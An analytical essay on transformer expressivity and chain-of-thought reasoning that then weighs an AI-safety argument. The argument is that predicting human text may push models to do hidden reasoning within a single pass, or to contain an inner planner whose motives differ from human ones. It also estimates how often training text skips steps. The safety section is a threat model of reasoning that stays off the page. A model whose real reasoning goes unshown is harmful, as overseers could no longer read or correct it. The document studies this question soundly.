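Merrill and Sabharwal's *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of meaningless padding tokens, such as the row of dots, can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) finds the same class when the transformer computes with numbers of about log *n* bits, and AC⁰ when the numbers have a fixed size. It explains that pause tokens widen the computation without lengthening it. For the map, they could provide room to store a fact about every pair of towns, but not the rounds needed to combine those facts.

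A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that, with padding and about (log *n*)^*d* passes for any whole number *d* ≥ 1, the network can solve exactly the problems in TC^*d*, the class for threshold circuits whose depth also grows as (log *n*)^*d*. A looped network can therefore take more serial steps without writing anything, so the limit of *L* steps per token applies to the standard design, not to language models in general.

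### Conclusions that depend on unproved conjectures

In their abstract, Merrill and Sabharwal call some simple reasoning problems "provably unsolvable" for transformers that answer at once. A footnote adds that this assumes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which nobody has proved. The proof places these transformers inside TC⁰, and following a finite-state machine is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If the classes were equal, a shallow transformer with enough padding could follow the cups through any number of swaps, and such problems would not require written steps.

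Other well-known examples depend on similar assumptions. Checking whether one-way roads connect two towns is out of reach only if TC⁰ differs from NL, a class between L and P. Solving systems of linear equations is out of reach only if TC⁰ differs from P. The claim that loops add power also needs such an assumption.

The limits don't depend on that assumption. Transformers without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, and those with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no AC⁰ circuit can tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, as *Applicative theories can count* (2026) notes. Written steps therefore provably add power in the fixed-precision setting of Li and colleagues, where a transformer can solve this problem with them but not without them.

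It is unclear which setting is more realistic. Models store numbers in 16 or 32 bits, which favours fixed precision, but log₂ *n* is only about 20 for a text of a million tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta also note that fixed precision prevents attention from spreading evenly over a long enough text.

In August 2026 their survey still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. The separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ must have been open too, since proving it would also have shown that TC⁰ and P differ. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) helps explain why progress is slow. Proving that deeper networks can answer yes-or-no questions that shallow ones can't, even by a slight margin, would yield a long-sought lower bound against TC⁰. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) reports the same kind of separation for networks with real-number inputs, but it doesn't carry over to threshold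 circuits. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the threshold-circuit case is the relevant one.

AI systems settled several famous questions about computation in the autumn of 2026, though not this one. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, describes the new algorithm. The refutation doesn't affect the theorems above, because none of them assumed the hypothesis.

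A proof that VP and VNP differ, which settles an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, appeared in November. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this doesn't separate P from NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than the usual kind. P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he didn't expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), thinks one is not far off. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough here, because P could still equal TC⁰.

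One of that autumn's results bears on a smaller claim by Merrill and Sabharwal, that a transformer with about *n* written steps can't handle every context-free language (the kind with nested structure, such as matching brackets) unless these languages can be parsed in roughly *n*² time. The best parsing method they cite takes as long as multiplying matrices. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has since proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so this method can't get down to *n*². Another method still might, so the claim remains conditional.

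Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and they are probably right. But many also believed the exponential time hypothesis, and Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the matrix multiplication exponent was 2. Those two upsets are a reason to be somewhat cautious about widely held conjectures.

A proof would show that no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length, but it would not show whether an actual model's 32 layers are enough for a chain of 200 steps. The doubling method on the map, for example, needs only eight rounds for 200 roads.

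### Why steps help when knowledge comes in pieces

Written steps can also help when depth is not an obstacle. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) attribute the benefit to the "locality of experience", meaning that training texts tend to cover a subject in small, overlapping pieces, so two related things may never appear in the same text. A model can connect them by writing down something that appears with each of them separately.

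Suppose that some texts about a valley report the rain and the height of the river, and others report the height of the river and whether the bridge is closed. No text mentions both the rain and the bridge. After rain, the river is high 80% of the time. The bridge closes on 90% of days when the river is high and on 5% of other days. If the river is the only way in which rain affects the bridge, then

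P(closed | rain) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

A model that has to predict the bridge's status directly from rain has had no examples of that prediction to learn from. It might fall back on how often the bridge is closed overall, which is 31% if it rains on three days in ten and the river is high on 10% of dry days. If the model first writes a sentence about the river, it makes two predictions, both of a kind it has seen before. After rain, it will write "high" in 80% of runs and then usually "closed". Over many runs, it will write "closed" 73% of the time, which is the correct rate.

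Any modern network has enough layers to compute this sum, but its training text never had rain followed directly by the bridge, so training did little to teach it the connection. The written step makes up for this gap.

This only works if the first event affects the last only through the middle step. If heavy rain also closes the bridge by causing landslides, a model that reasons only about the river will underestimate the risk, however carefully it writes out its steps. The two sets of texts must also describe the same middle step. If one set reported the river's height and the other only its colour, the model would have no shared step to write.

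Li and colleagues doubt that the information in the steps explains the benefit. Models improve when a user merely asks them to think step by step, and even when the worked examples in the prompt contain wrong reasoning. They take this as a sign that the form of a chain of thought matters at least as much as its content. But a wrong example in the prompt may still lead the model to write useful steps of its own, and the padding results imply that tokens without content add no serial depth. The two explanations are also compatible, because both require the written words to carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next.

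### How much of the planner is on the page

When a model copies the alphabetical traveller's worked reasoning, it is nearly true that the planner is in the text and the network only carries out its steps. No single pass of the network compares the two roads out of Ash by where they lead. The notes record that Birch failed and Cove succeeded, so anyone who reads them can follow the comparison.

But few people search alphabetically. If each town has three roads onward and the goal is ten roads away, there are 59,049 routes to try. A traveller who can rule out one road in three at every town has 1,024 left, and one who always recognises the right road writes down only ten towns. Better judgement makes the notes shorter, and a network that predicts them has to supply that judgement within a pass. It may use a rule of thumb, such as preferring roads that lead north, or look a few towns ahead in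 its layers. If it looks ahead, it runs a small planner inside the pass, and only the planner's choice appears in the notes.

How much of the planning appears in the text depends on the size of the steps. Fully worked reasoning has small steps by definition. When a proof introduces a polynomial without explaining where it came from, that step is large, and the network's own computation matters most at such steps.

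The network's internal vectors from earlier positions may also contain estimates that were never written down, for instance that Cove looks better than Birch. In the standard design, those vectors depend only on the fixed weights and the text up to that point, so a fresh copy of the network given the same text would compute the same vectors. The text therefore determines the state of the search, but a person reading it may not be able to tell what that state is.

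What the loop copies also depends on what people publish. A guidebook gives the route as "Ash, Cove, Elm, Ford" and leaves out Birch and Dale, which makes the text shorter but puts all the difficulty of predicting it in the first choice. Suppose a network knows which roads leave each town but doesn't look any further. After "Ash" it gives Birch and Cove equal probability and loses 1 bit. It predicts the other two words with no loss, because only one new town is available each time, so its average loss is a third of a bit per word. With the traveller's full notes, the same kind of simple lookup predicts all nine words with no loss.

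A network trained only on such guidebooks might learn to look ahead, or it might learn which towns usually appear on good routes. It would not learn to turn back, because the guidebooks contain no examples of it. If it wrote "Birch" by mistake and then "Dale", it would not have learned to write "stuck", and might well continue with "Ford" although no road leads there. The result would look like a finished solution but lack the search that makes solutions reliable, so some researchers train models on complete search records, including dead ends.

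## The argument that skipped steps force computation inside the model

Some AI safety researchers think much of human writing is like a guidebook that gives the route and leaves out the search, so a good enough predictor would have to redo a lot of people's thinking internally. The argument has five premises:

1. Much of what people write depends on thinking that the text doesn't show.
2. A predictor that worked out this thinking would predict the text better.
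3. Training rewards the improvement enough for a network to learn the computation.
4. The network has enough layers to do the computation in a single forward pass.
5. What the network learns amounts to simulating the author, or contains a planner.

If the first four premises are true, language models reason in their layers. This is a worry about planners only if the fifth is also true. The premises also have to hold for the same pieces of text.

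### Thinking that stays off the page

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 32, he argues that words are an outer layer that only traces our real thoughts. The thoughts underneath can't be put into a dataset, so no system can learn them by direct imitation. He concludes that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely on human words, unless the system is powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". He adds that such a system no longer really works by imitating human thought.

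The item objects to a hope about safety, that if an AI learned to think by copying people's written reasoning, its thinking might stay human and readable. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI would either be too weak to matter or have something else inside it. The item is only a few sentences long and doesn't estimate how good a predictor has to be before the inner intelligences appear.

The argument also applies when the skipped thoughts could have been put into words. In an online discussion the same year, one participant pointed to the answer sheet of a multiple-choice maths test, which contains the results of a lot of thinking but none of the thinking. The commenter suggested that text like this might push models to do in a single pass what people do slowly and deliberately. If the questions come first and each has four options, a predictor that can't do the maths has a loss of 2 bits per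 answer, while one that can has a loss of almost zero.

In the same discussion, the essayist Gwern Branwen observed that ordinary text usually answers a hard question immediately, without showing the working. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, therefore also answered such questions immediately, and it was often wrong. Branwen argued that a single pass is too little thinking for a new problem unless the model has memorised the answer or learned a strategy for finding it.

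This supports the first premise, but it also shows that little follows from that premise alone. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text in which answers directly follow hard questions. It learned to expect an answer next, in many cases without learning how to work it out.

### Predicting an author can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a network trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. He wrote that no law limits a predictor to the author's level of intelligence, and that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than writing a realistic one. He cited a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow.

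Errors show how this can be true. Suppose a child writes 52 − 38 = 26 because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The child only has to apply this rule. A predictor that has seen three of the child's earlier sums has to notice that they don't follow the correct method, find the rule that fits them, and apply it to the new numbers. It also needs the correct method to predict the other children's answers.

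Yudkowsky also points to the time people put into their writing. Someone may spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, while the network has to predict each word in however many serial steps its layers allow.

Some of his other examples are less convincing. He mentions the results sections of scientific papers, and news stories whose outcome nobody could have foreseen. Much of the difficulty in predicting these comes from missing information about the world, which reasoning from the page can't supply. He also imagines a mind that hears someone make up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa" and gives a 20% probability to the next one, "mongo". The loss on that word would then be about 2.3 bits, but it is unclear how much thinking harder about the first three words could reduce the loss.

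One critic replied that a predictor would waste its limited resources on guesses like this. The critic divides errors into systematic ones, such as the child's subtraction, and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produced it. Predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers. This seems right, and it means the second premise applies only to the part of the loss that is a computational gap.

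Another commenter replying to Yudkowsky pointed out that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. A record of a chess game, for example, may list the winner before the moves. If a predictor were good enough, a user could write "White wins" at the top and get better moves from it than any player in its training data made. The commenter expected the limits of real networks and training to rule out the most extreme cases. So the loss doesn't limit a network to human ability, but we can't infer from this how far above or below that level training will take it.

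### A large gap that training can't close

Yudkowsky's example of a hash, a code calculated from a text, printed before the text itself shows that predicting text can be much harder than producing it. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, a computer can calculate the hash of a short text almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable text from its hash.

Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its text of 20 random lowercase letters. Without the hash, the loss on a text is 20 × log₂ 26, or about 94 bits. Given the hash, the irreducible uncertainty is almost zero, because two such texts would almost never have the same hash. The computational gap is therefore about 94 bits per text. A computer trying a trillion texts a second would need about 600 million years to try them all.

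The first two premises hold for this page, since the texts follow from the hashes and a predictor that worked out the texts would save 94 bits per entry. But a network trained on millions of such pages would still lose those 94 bits. Training makes small changes to the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and no small change helps here, because a network with half of a method for inverting the hash would predict as badly as one with none.

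Putting the text before the hash makes the calculation easy, but it doesn't make the task much easier to learn. Predicting the hash then only requires running SHA-256 forwards, which takes 64 rounds, each depending on the one before. A network that had learned only the first 32 rounds, even perfectly, would still do no better than guessing, so training would not reinforce those rounds before the network had learned the rest.

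Multiplication is different because partial knowledge helps. A network that learns to predict only the last digit of 47 × 86 immediately lowers its loss by 3.3 bits, and it can improve from there. Yudkowsky's other example, a list in which each product of two primes comes before the primes, includes both kinds of problem. If the primes have 300 digits each, a network can do very little to predict the first one. Once the first prime is given, division yields the second, and even a crude method gets some of its digits. For instance, if the product ends in 1 and the first prime ends in 3, the second must end in 7.

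In a reply to Yudkowsky, another commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. Someone who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time, and we can't infer what that player has learned from how hard perfect play would be.

Most human thinking is probably much closer to multiplication than to a hash. A chess position may allow 30 legal moves, so a predictor that knows only the rules has a loss of about 4.9 bits on the next move. It does better if it has learned that players usually recapture a lost piece, and better again if it looks one move ahead. The predictor can therefore learn the players' thinking in small steps, but simple heuristics can provide much of the improvement before it does any search, so learning to search can only reduce the loss that remains.

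### What a hidden inference is worth to training

The third premise is about amounts, so it helps to put numbers on it. The numbers here are invented, and only measurements of real text could replace them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 turns on a hidden inference, and that working it out would save 2 bits, as it would on the answer sheet. The average gain is then

2 bits ÷ 10,000 = 0.0002 bits per token

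A reduction of 0.0002 bits per token is about 1/4,000 of the per-token loss of OpenAI's recent models on the company's code. If one token in 20 is a comma, a network could get the same reduction by lowering its average loss on commas by 0.004 bits.

But training runs are very long. The table assumes 10 trillion tokens.

| Share of tokens that turn on a hidden inference | Average gain, in bits per token | Number of such tokens in training |
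|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 10 million |

Whether a billion examples is enough depends on how often the same computation would help. A training batch of 4 million tokens would contain about 400 of these inferences. If all 400 need the same computation, they push the weights in the same direction, and so will the next 400. If they need 400 unrelated computations, the weights get only one push toward each, and that computation may not come up again for a long time.

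Finzi and colleagues minimise the sum of a program's length and its loss on the data. We can use that sum to roughly estimate how often a computation must be used to justify its length. Suppose the computation takes a million weights of 16 bits each, or 16 million bits in total. That is a small fraction of one layer in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. If each use reduces the loss by 2 bits, the savings equal the added length after 8 million uses.

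If one computation serves all billion hidden inferences, it saves 2 billion bits, which is 125 times as many as it requires. If instead there are 10,000 unrelated kinds of inference, all equally common, each kind comes up 100,000 times, and a computation that serves only that kind saves 200,000 bits. That is far fewer than it requires, even though the text contains as many hidden inferences as before.

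Real text probably lies between these cases. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), an essay on why bigger models keep improving, argues that natural data generally contains features whose frequencies follow a power law. Suppose the 10,000 kinds follow a simple power law in which the second most common appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common kind then appears about 100 million times and the rarest about 10,000 times. Only the 12 most common kinds appear more than 8 million times, and they cover a little under a third of the hidden inferences.

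This calculation leaves out a lot. Training doesn't explicitly penalize a network for each weight it uses, and a single fact may take so few weights that it becomes worth storing after far fewer uses. A new computation can also reuse parts the network already has, such as the ability to compare two numbers, so it may need far fewer than a million new weights. There seems to be no published figure for how often a computation of a given size must recur before a network learns it.

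The size of the network matters too. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that the power laws seen when models are scaled up already suggest that a larger model can learn part of the data that a smaller one would never learn, even with unlimited training text. If so, more examples are not always enough, and a larger network might learn an inference that is too rare for today's network. Branwen's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* similarly suggests that small models trained on little data learn superficial or memorised patterns, but that hard and varied enough problems can force networks into "true learning".

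The third premise therefore depends mostly on how much different kinds of human thinking have in common. Yudkowsky thinks they share a lot. He writes elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* that complicated thinking machines work because of a relatively simple core structure, and that this is why general intelligence exists rather than just many special-purpose tricks. If he is right, a network could learn that core once and use it to predict chess players, negotiators and engineers, as in the case where one computation serves a billion inferences. A general ability to compare options by their results would then be well worth learning.

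Alternatively, most of the work may be specific to each subject. Comparing two options is a small operation, but predicting what will happen after a knight moves or a bridge closes takes a lot of separate knowledge. A network might learn that knowledge subject by subject, along with habits that make a general search unnecessary. I expect some of both. The difference matters because, according to the calculation, the same average gain could be enough for a network to learn one general planner but too small for it to learn any of 10,000 specialized ones.

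### What fits into a single pass

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, set out the opposing case in 2022. He compares a single forward pass to human intuition and a written chain of thought to deliberate thinking. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a 200-millisecond thought can involve only about 200 serial steps. GPT-3, with its 96 layers, performs roughly as many steps for each token, a few hundred matrix multiplications in sequence. People use intuition for many things, but they do long calculations and careful planning through a series of thoughts, and Roger expects the same of language models.

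He also expects this limit to last, because the number of layers grows only as about the fourth root of training computation. By that rule, a model trained with 10,000 times as much computation would have only ten times as many layers.

Roger also thinks very little human text contains reasoning that a determined reader couldn't follow. A network trained only to predict human text can use only the patterns in that text, and he argues that it would need many examples of such reasoning before learning special machinery for it was worthwhile. He would like someone to investigate this and doesn't present it as an established result.

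Roger's rarity argument is weaker evidence against skipped steps than against exotic forms of hidden reasoning. Reasoning that no reader could follow may well be rare, but answer sheets, bare conclusions and finished routes are not obviously rare. A reader can reconstruct many of the steps they leave out, and the network would be learning to do the same.

Roger's argument about depth applies to skipped steps, but the comparison with intuition is loose. He says that intuition can do very complex things, and that great players of real-time strategy games often make strategic decisions without deliberating. He also accepts that networks beat people at tasks the networks have trained on an enormous amount, such as predicting the next word. A shallow computation can therefore be very capable if the network is wide enough and has seen enough examples.

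Branwen adds that much of a network's computation goes unused, because the whole network runs for every token and most tokens are easy to predict. A network reading a long question could start working on parts of the answer while it processes the easy words, and later positions could then use the results. This would help with a problem that splits into parallel parts, but it adds no serial depth.

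The commenter with the answer sheet asked why such text wouldn't push deliberate thinking into a single pass. Roger replied that his claim was about which abilities come first. He agreed that an unimaginably large network would far outperform people at everything without writing anything down. But he said that by the time a model could do a hard task in one pass, a weaker model would already have been doing it in writing.

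Roger also predicted that models without a chain of thought would remain very bad at tasks people can't do by intuition at all, even with a lot of training. The AI Security Institute found that recent models solve hard problems with no written reasoning, which counts against this prediction. The evidence isn't decisive, because those models were also trained with reinforcement learning and his prediction was about models that only learn to predict text.

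### From working out the answer to containing a planner

Even if a network computes an author's missing steps, it could do so by simulating the reasoner or by taking a shortcut. Simulating the reasoner means going through the same intermediate states as the author, with the same dependencies between them. A shortcut reaches the same conclusion by a different and usually shallower route. In the fifth premise, a simulated reasoner and a planner are two versions of one conclusion, but Yudkowsky separates them in his own argument.

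He denies that language models are simulators. He writes that predicting how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't mostly consist of behaving like a handaxe. He compares the predictor to an actress who can work out what errors someone will make and perform them without being prone to them herself. On this view, the network contains an intelligence that studies people, and he thinks it would be surprising if it thought as they do. Such an intelligence is more alarming than a simulation of a human author, because there is less reason to expect it to share human motives. The first four premises don't establish this stronger claim. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have disputed several arguments of this type.

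In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, responds to item 32. He calls it fairly plausible, but not at all obvious, that too much of human thinking happens beneath the surface for imitation to produce powerful systems. Progress in language models over the previous five years had led him to think there was something like a 50% chance that imitating human thought would still be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. He also suggests that even if language is only a shallow shadow of thought, AI could learn much of how to think by predicting people, because the feedback loops are so short, with each predicted token checked against the actual one.

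Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so today's strongest models are not trained by imitation alone. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubt about how far imitation can go. It doesn't support his claim about inner intelligences, since developers may have turned to reinforcement learning because prediction had not produced the abilities they wanted.

Christiano also noted that some techniques fall between Yudkowsky's two extremes of copying individual reasoning steps and training purely on outcomes. In the discussion that followed, he distinguished two ways a language model might optimize. It might search for good plans because it is imitating people who do so, or it might imitate people well because it is already searching internally. He thought existing models were strongly of the first type, because it was much easier to get them to solve a problem by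 having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them text they could predict only by solving it themselves.

In a later reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested comparing two ways of using the same model: having it directly predict how a news story will turn out, and having it predict what a person would write while thinking through the story step by step. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. If the direct prediction is better, the model is using knowledge or computation that the imitated person would not have written down. He thought each method was better in some respects. He agreed that in the limit a model would be intelligent in order to predict people and would barely use their steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then.

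## How common each kind of text is

Whether training would reward a general planner depends partly on how often hidden inferences appear in text, and the only figures for that so far have been invented. Roger guessed that reasoning no reader could follow is very rare, and Branwen guessed that text usually gives answers to hard questions without the working, but neither counted. There seems to be no direct count of how much training text spells out its reasoning, skips steps or gives only a conclusion. Researchers have measured parts of this, mostly while trying to pick better training data, and their measurements are enough to set loose upper and lower bounds.

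### Labels for reasoning on web pages

Most collections of web text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) cut it down to 23.6 billion English documents, totaling 24 trillion tokens, and labeled each one for reasoning depth.

| Label | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | Facts, with no sign of reasoning about them |
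| Basic | Simple analysis with little explanation |
| Intermediate | Some logical steps that connect ideas, but not in depth |
| Advanced | Several steps of reasoning, thoroughly explained |
| Exceptional | New theories, proofs or long chains of thought |

A small language model assigned the labels. On 2,017 random documents, its reasoning labels matched those of two much larger models 98% of the time. But chance alone would have produced 89%, because a model could give two labels per document, any overlap counted as a match, and most documents probably fall into a few of the levels. Six people also labelled 1,150 documents for reasoning depth and three other properties. On average, each of them agreed more with the large models than with the other people, so the boundaries between levels are partly subjective.

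The paper doesn't report what share of documents falls at each level. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), a study of how to recover useful text from low-ranked web pages, reports shares for text grouped by how quickly it goes out of date. Of the most time-sensitive text, which is mostly news, 35.6% shows no reasoning, 58% shows only basic reasoning, and the remaining 6.4% shows intermediate or advanced reasoning. In text that never goes out of date, intermediate and advanced reasoning together make up 32.4% of the tokens, and advanced reasoning alone makes up 5.6%. If the combined share for all other text falls between these two extremes, then between 6% and 32% of web text contains at least intermediate reasoning.

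This range covers only reasoning that a reader can see. A chess record would probably get the label "no reasoning", because it lists moves without discussing them. A list of opening hours would get the same label, although it took almost no thought to write and the chess players thought hard about their moves. A proof gets the top label for the steps written on the page. Authors who reason a lot probably also skip a lot, since they have more steps to skip, but the labels don't measure this.

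Web pages are only part of training text. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, used models to label over three billion documents, including German web pages and German PDFs. Analytical reasoning was about 12 times as common in the PDFs as in FineWeb-2, one of the web collections. There are 36 million of the PDFs and 496 million German pages in FineWeb-2, so the PDFs contain almost as many analytical documents as those pages do. An estimate based on the FineWeb-2 pages alone would miss nearly half of the analytical documents in the two sources. However, Idahl and colleagues checked their labels against the output of a commercial model, not against human judgment. Their instructions also tell the labelling models to count certain words and structures, so a page that reasons without words like "therefore" might score too low.

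Other groups have scored text for reasoning, but not to measure how common it is. *Meta-rater* (2025) used a model to rate about a million documents from 0 to 5, and *NaturalReasoning* (2025) used one to find documents with sophisticated reasoning in order to turn them into exam-style questions. Both used the results to select material, which requires only a ranking.

### Mathematical text and its missing false starts

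Mathematical pages are among the most likely to show worked reasoning, but they are rare. About 0.5% of the documents in Essential-Web are labeled as mathematics. In a check of 42 hand-picked mathematics sites, 98% of the pages had this label, so it misses few pages that are mainly about mathematics, though it would miss a nurse's dose calculation on a nursing forum.

Developers have also built collections of mathematical web text by filtering crawls. Hojel and colleagues list the sizes of several:

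| Collection | Tokens | Compared with 24 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 12 billion | 0.05% |
| FineMath 3+ | 32 billion | 0.13% |
| DeepSeekMath | 120 billion | 0.5% |
| MegaMath, web part | 264 billion | 1.1% |

The percentages are rough because the developers did not all start from the same pages. The largest collection is 22 times the size of the smallest, so the share of web text counted as mathematics depends heavily on the filter. Even a strict filter lets in other subjects. Essential-Web's scheme labels only 61.9% of the documents in FineMath 3+ as mathematics, and much of the rest is physics and economics.

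In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to count four habits of good problem solvers in 200,000 random documents from two of these collections, OpenWebMath and FineMath. The habits were checking a result, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. The first two were infrequent, even in text that developers had selected for mathematical reasoning.

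This is fairly good evidence that mathematical writing leaves out most of the search. But the researchers looked for explicit signs of search, such as a remark that an approach won't work, and a written search doesn't have to contain any. In the same study, a model learning to solve number puzzles at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it tried one combination after another without commenting on the failures. Some written working by people looks like that too, and a count of explicit signs could easily miss it.

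*OpenThoughts* (2025) describes a search for longer records of thinking. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell reasoning models' chains of thought from ordinary web text, ran it on a large web collection and examined some of the highest-ranked texts. None resembled a chain of thought, and one was the publication details of a school algebra textbook. They conclude that Common Crawl doesn't contain large amounts of such text. I accept this for text in the style of a reasoning model. But people who think aloud on forums write differently, and a classifier whose only positive examples were models' chains of thought may have missed their posts.

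### Steps that proofs and arguments skip

The de Bruijn factor is a rough measure of the steps skipped in a mathematical proof. It is the length of a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line, divided by the length of the ordinary proof it is based on. People often quote a value of about four, but this doesn't necessarily mean that an ordinary proof leaves out three-quarters of its reasoning.

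The factor by which a formal proof is longer than the ordinary one is good evidence that proofs skip steps, but it doesn't measure how many tokens depend on those steps. For example, a formal version of the line "Since *n*² is even, *n* is even" might suppose that *n* is odd, write it as 2*k* + 1, square this to get 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, note that the result is odd, and derive a contradiction. None of this helps much in predicting the last word of the line, because the sentence is so familiar that a network can give "even" a high probability from memory. The factor also depends on the software. If a single command does all the algebra, the formal proof gets shorter, although a human reader has just as much to fill in. Formal proofs also leave out false starts, as ordinary ones do, so the factor doesn't count them.

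Everyday arguments skip steps as well. "The inspector found cracks in the bridge, so the council should close it" relies on the unstated premise that the cracks make the bridge dangerous. In argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments in text, some researchers have annotators write out such premises. The resulting collections are useful for studying what people leave out, but less so for estimating how often they do it. This is because the researchers start from passages that contain an argument, and a determined annotator can find an unstated premise in almost any such passage.

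Most such premises are also common knowledge, which is why the author left them out. A network can learn that reports of cracks tend to come before calls for closure, and it can use that pattern without a chain of steps. A skipped premise is therefore much weaker evidence of a computational gap than a skipped calculation.

### Answer keys, games, tables and code

An answer key might begin "1. C 2. A 3. D". If each number, full stop and letter is one token, a third of the tokens are letters, which depend on work that the key doesn't show. Few other texts have such a high proportion of answers given without the reasoning behind them.

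Still, a predictor can only do the missing work if it can see the questions. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a census of formatting marks in training text, the median book in its sample has 77,297 tokens. Hojel and colleagues trained their test models on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so a book of that length fills more than nine. If the questions are in chapter 3 and the answer key is at the back, the model sees the answers without the questions. Its loss on those answers then comes from missing information, which no amount of reasoning can supply. If the same key came directly below a ten-question quiz, a network that could work out the answers would predict it better than one that could not. Training on longer sequences puts some of the distant keys in the same sequence as their questions.

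Game records also contain many choices whose reasoning is hidden. But strong players know many openings by heart, and some later moves are forced, so only a fraction of the moves are hard.

Tables of results, by contrast, mostly contain information that a reader couldn't calculate from the earlier text. If a shop sold 120, 135 and 150 units in three months, nobody can work out those figures from the column headings, but anyone who has them can calculate the total of 405 and the average of 135. In a table with 40 measurements and one row of totals, only the totals can be calculated from the other entries.

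Code falls somewhere in the middle. Programmers usually publish the version that works and not the versions that failed. Suppose a program checks whether any price in a list is higher than the next one:

```
for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
    if prices[i] > prices[i + 1]:
```

The "- 1" is there because the last price has no next one to compare it with. The programmer knew that when writing the first line, but a network that reads from left to right hasn't yet seen the comparison, so to predict the "- 1" it has to infer from the earlier code what the loop is for. The "- 1" is then a clue to the second line. Most of the other tokens in these two lines are brackets, names and keywords that need little thought.

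About 5% to 8% of the documents in Essential-Web are about computing, depending on how strict the filter is. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean and English language model, lists a code collection of 152 billion tokens in a training set of 3.46 trillion, or about 4%.

### Why counting pages misleads

The median document in every web collection in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* is less than a hundredth as long as the median book, so a count of documents gives a book the same weight as a web page with fewer than 800 tokens. Pages with more reasoning also tend to be longer. One filter in *Essential-Web v1.0* keeps accurate programming pages with at least intermediate reasoning. These pages make up 0.18% of the documents but 0.6% of the tokens, because they average about 3,400 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for the whole collection.

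Counting tokens instead of documents solves only part of the problem, since one page can mix all the kinds of text. A page about a garden pump might include this:

> The pump moves 40 litres a minute, and the tank holds 3,000 litres. We fitted it in 2011 and it has needed little attention since. If we start at nine, we should be done by quarter past ten.

The writer divided 3,000 by 40 to get 75 minutes, converted that to an hour and a quarter, and added it to nine o'clock. Only the last three of the 38 words depend on this calculation. If the rest of the page is 960 words about hoses and fittings, about 3 words in 1,000 depend on an unwritten calculation. Any label for the whole page, from "no reasoning" to "intermediate", would be a poor guide to that proportion.

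*Programming with Data* (2026) uses a finer scale, which helps a little. It scores short chunks of text by the number of inferences that depend on one another. A chunk gets 3 out of 5 for a sequence of two or three dependent steps, and 4 for a longer sequence or for a conclusion that needs several independent premises. This is close to counting serial steps, but it counts only steps present in the text. The pump passage would therefore score low, and would score higher if the writer had shown the division.

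The argument from hidden steps requires a count of the tokens whose prediction depends on an unwritten inference. To test a token, a researcher could insert the missing step and measure how far the loss falls. For example, they could compare a network's loss on "quarter past ten" with and without the sentence "That takes 75 minutes" before it. This would apply the comparison used to measure usable information to one token at a time. The inserted sentence must follow from what is already on the page. A note that the tiler allows a tenth for breakage, for example, would add information as well as saving computation.

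### Text that models wrote

Much of today's training text comes from other models, and it differs from human text with respect to hidden steps. Some of it is hard to identify. Essential-Web labels machine-generated pages, but the examples given for that label are placeholder text and garbled text. Its crawls run into 2024, and a fluent chatbot article in them would probably be classed as human-written.

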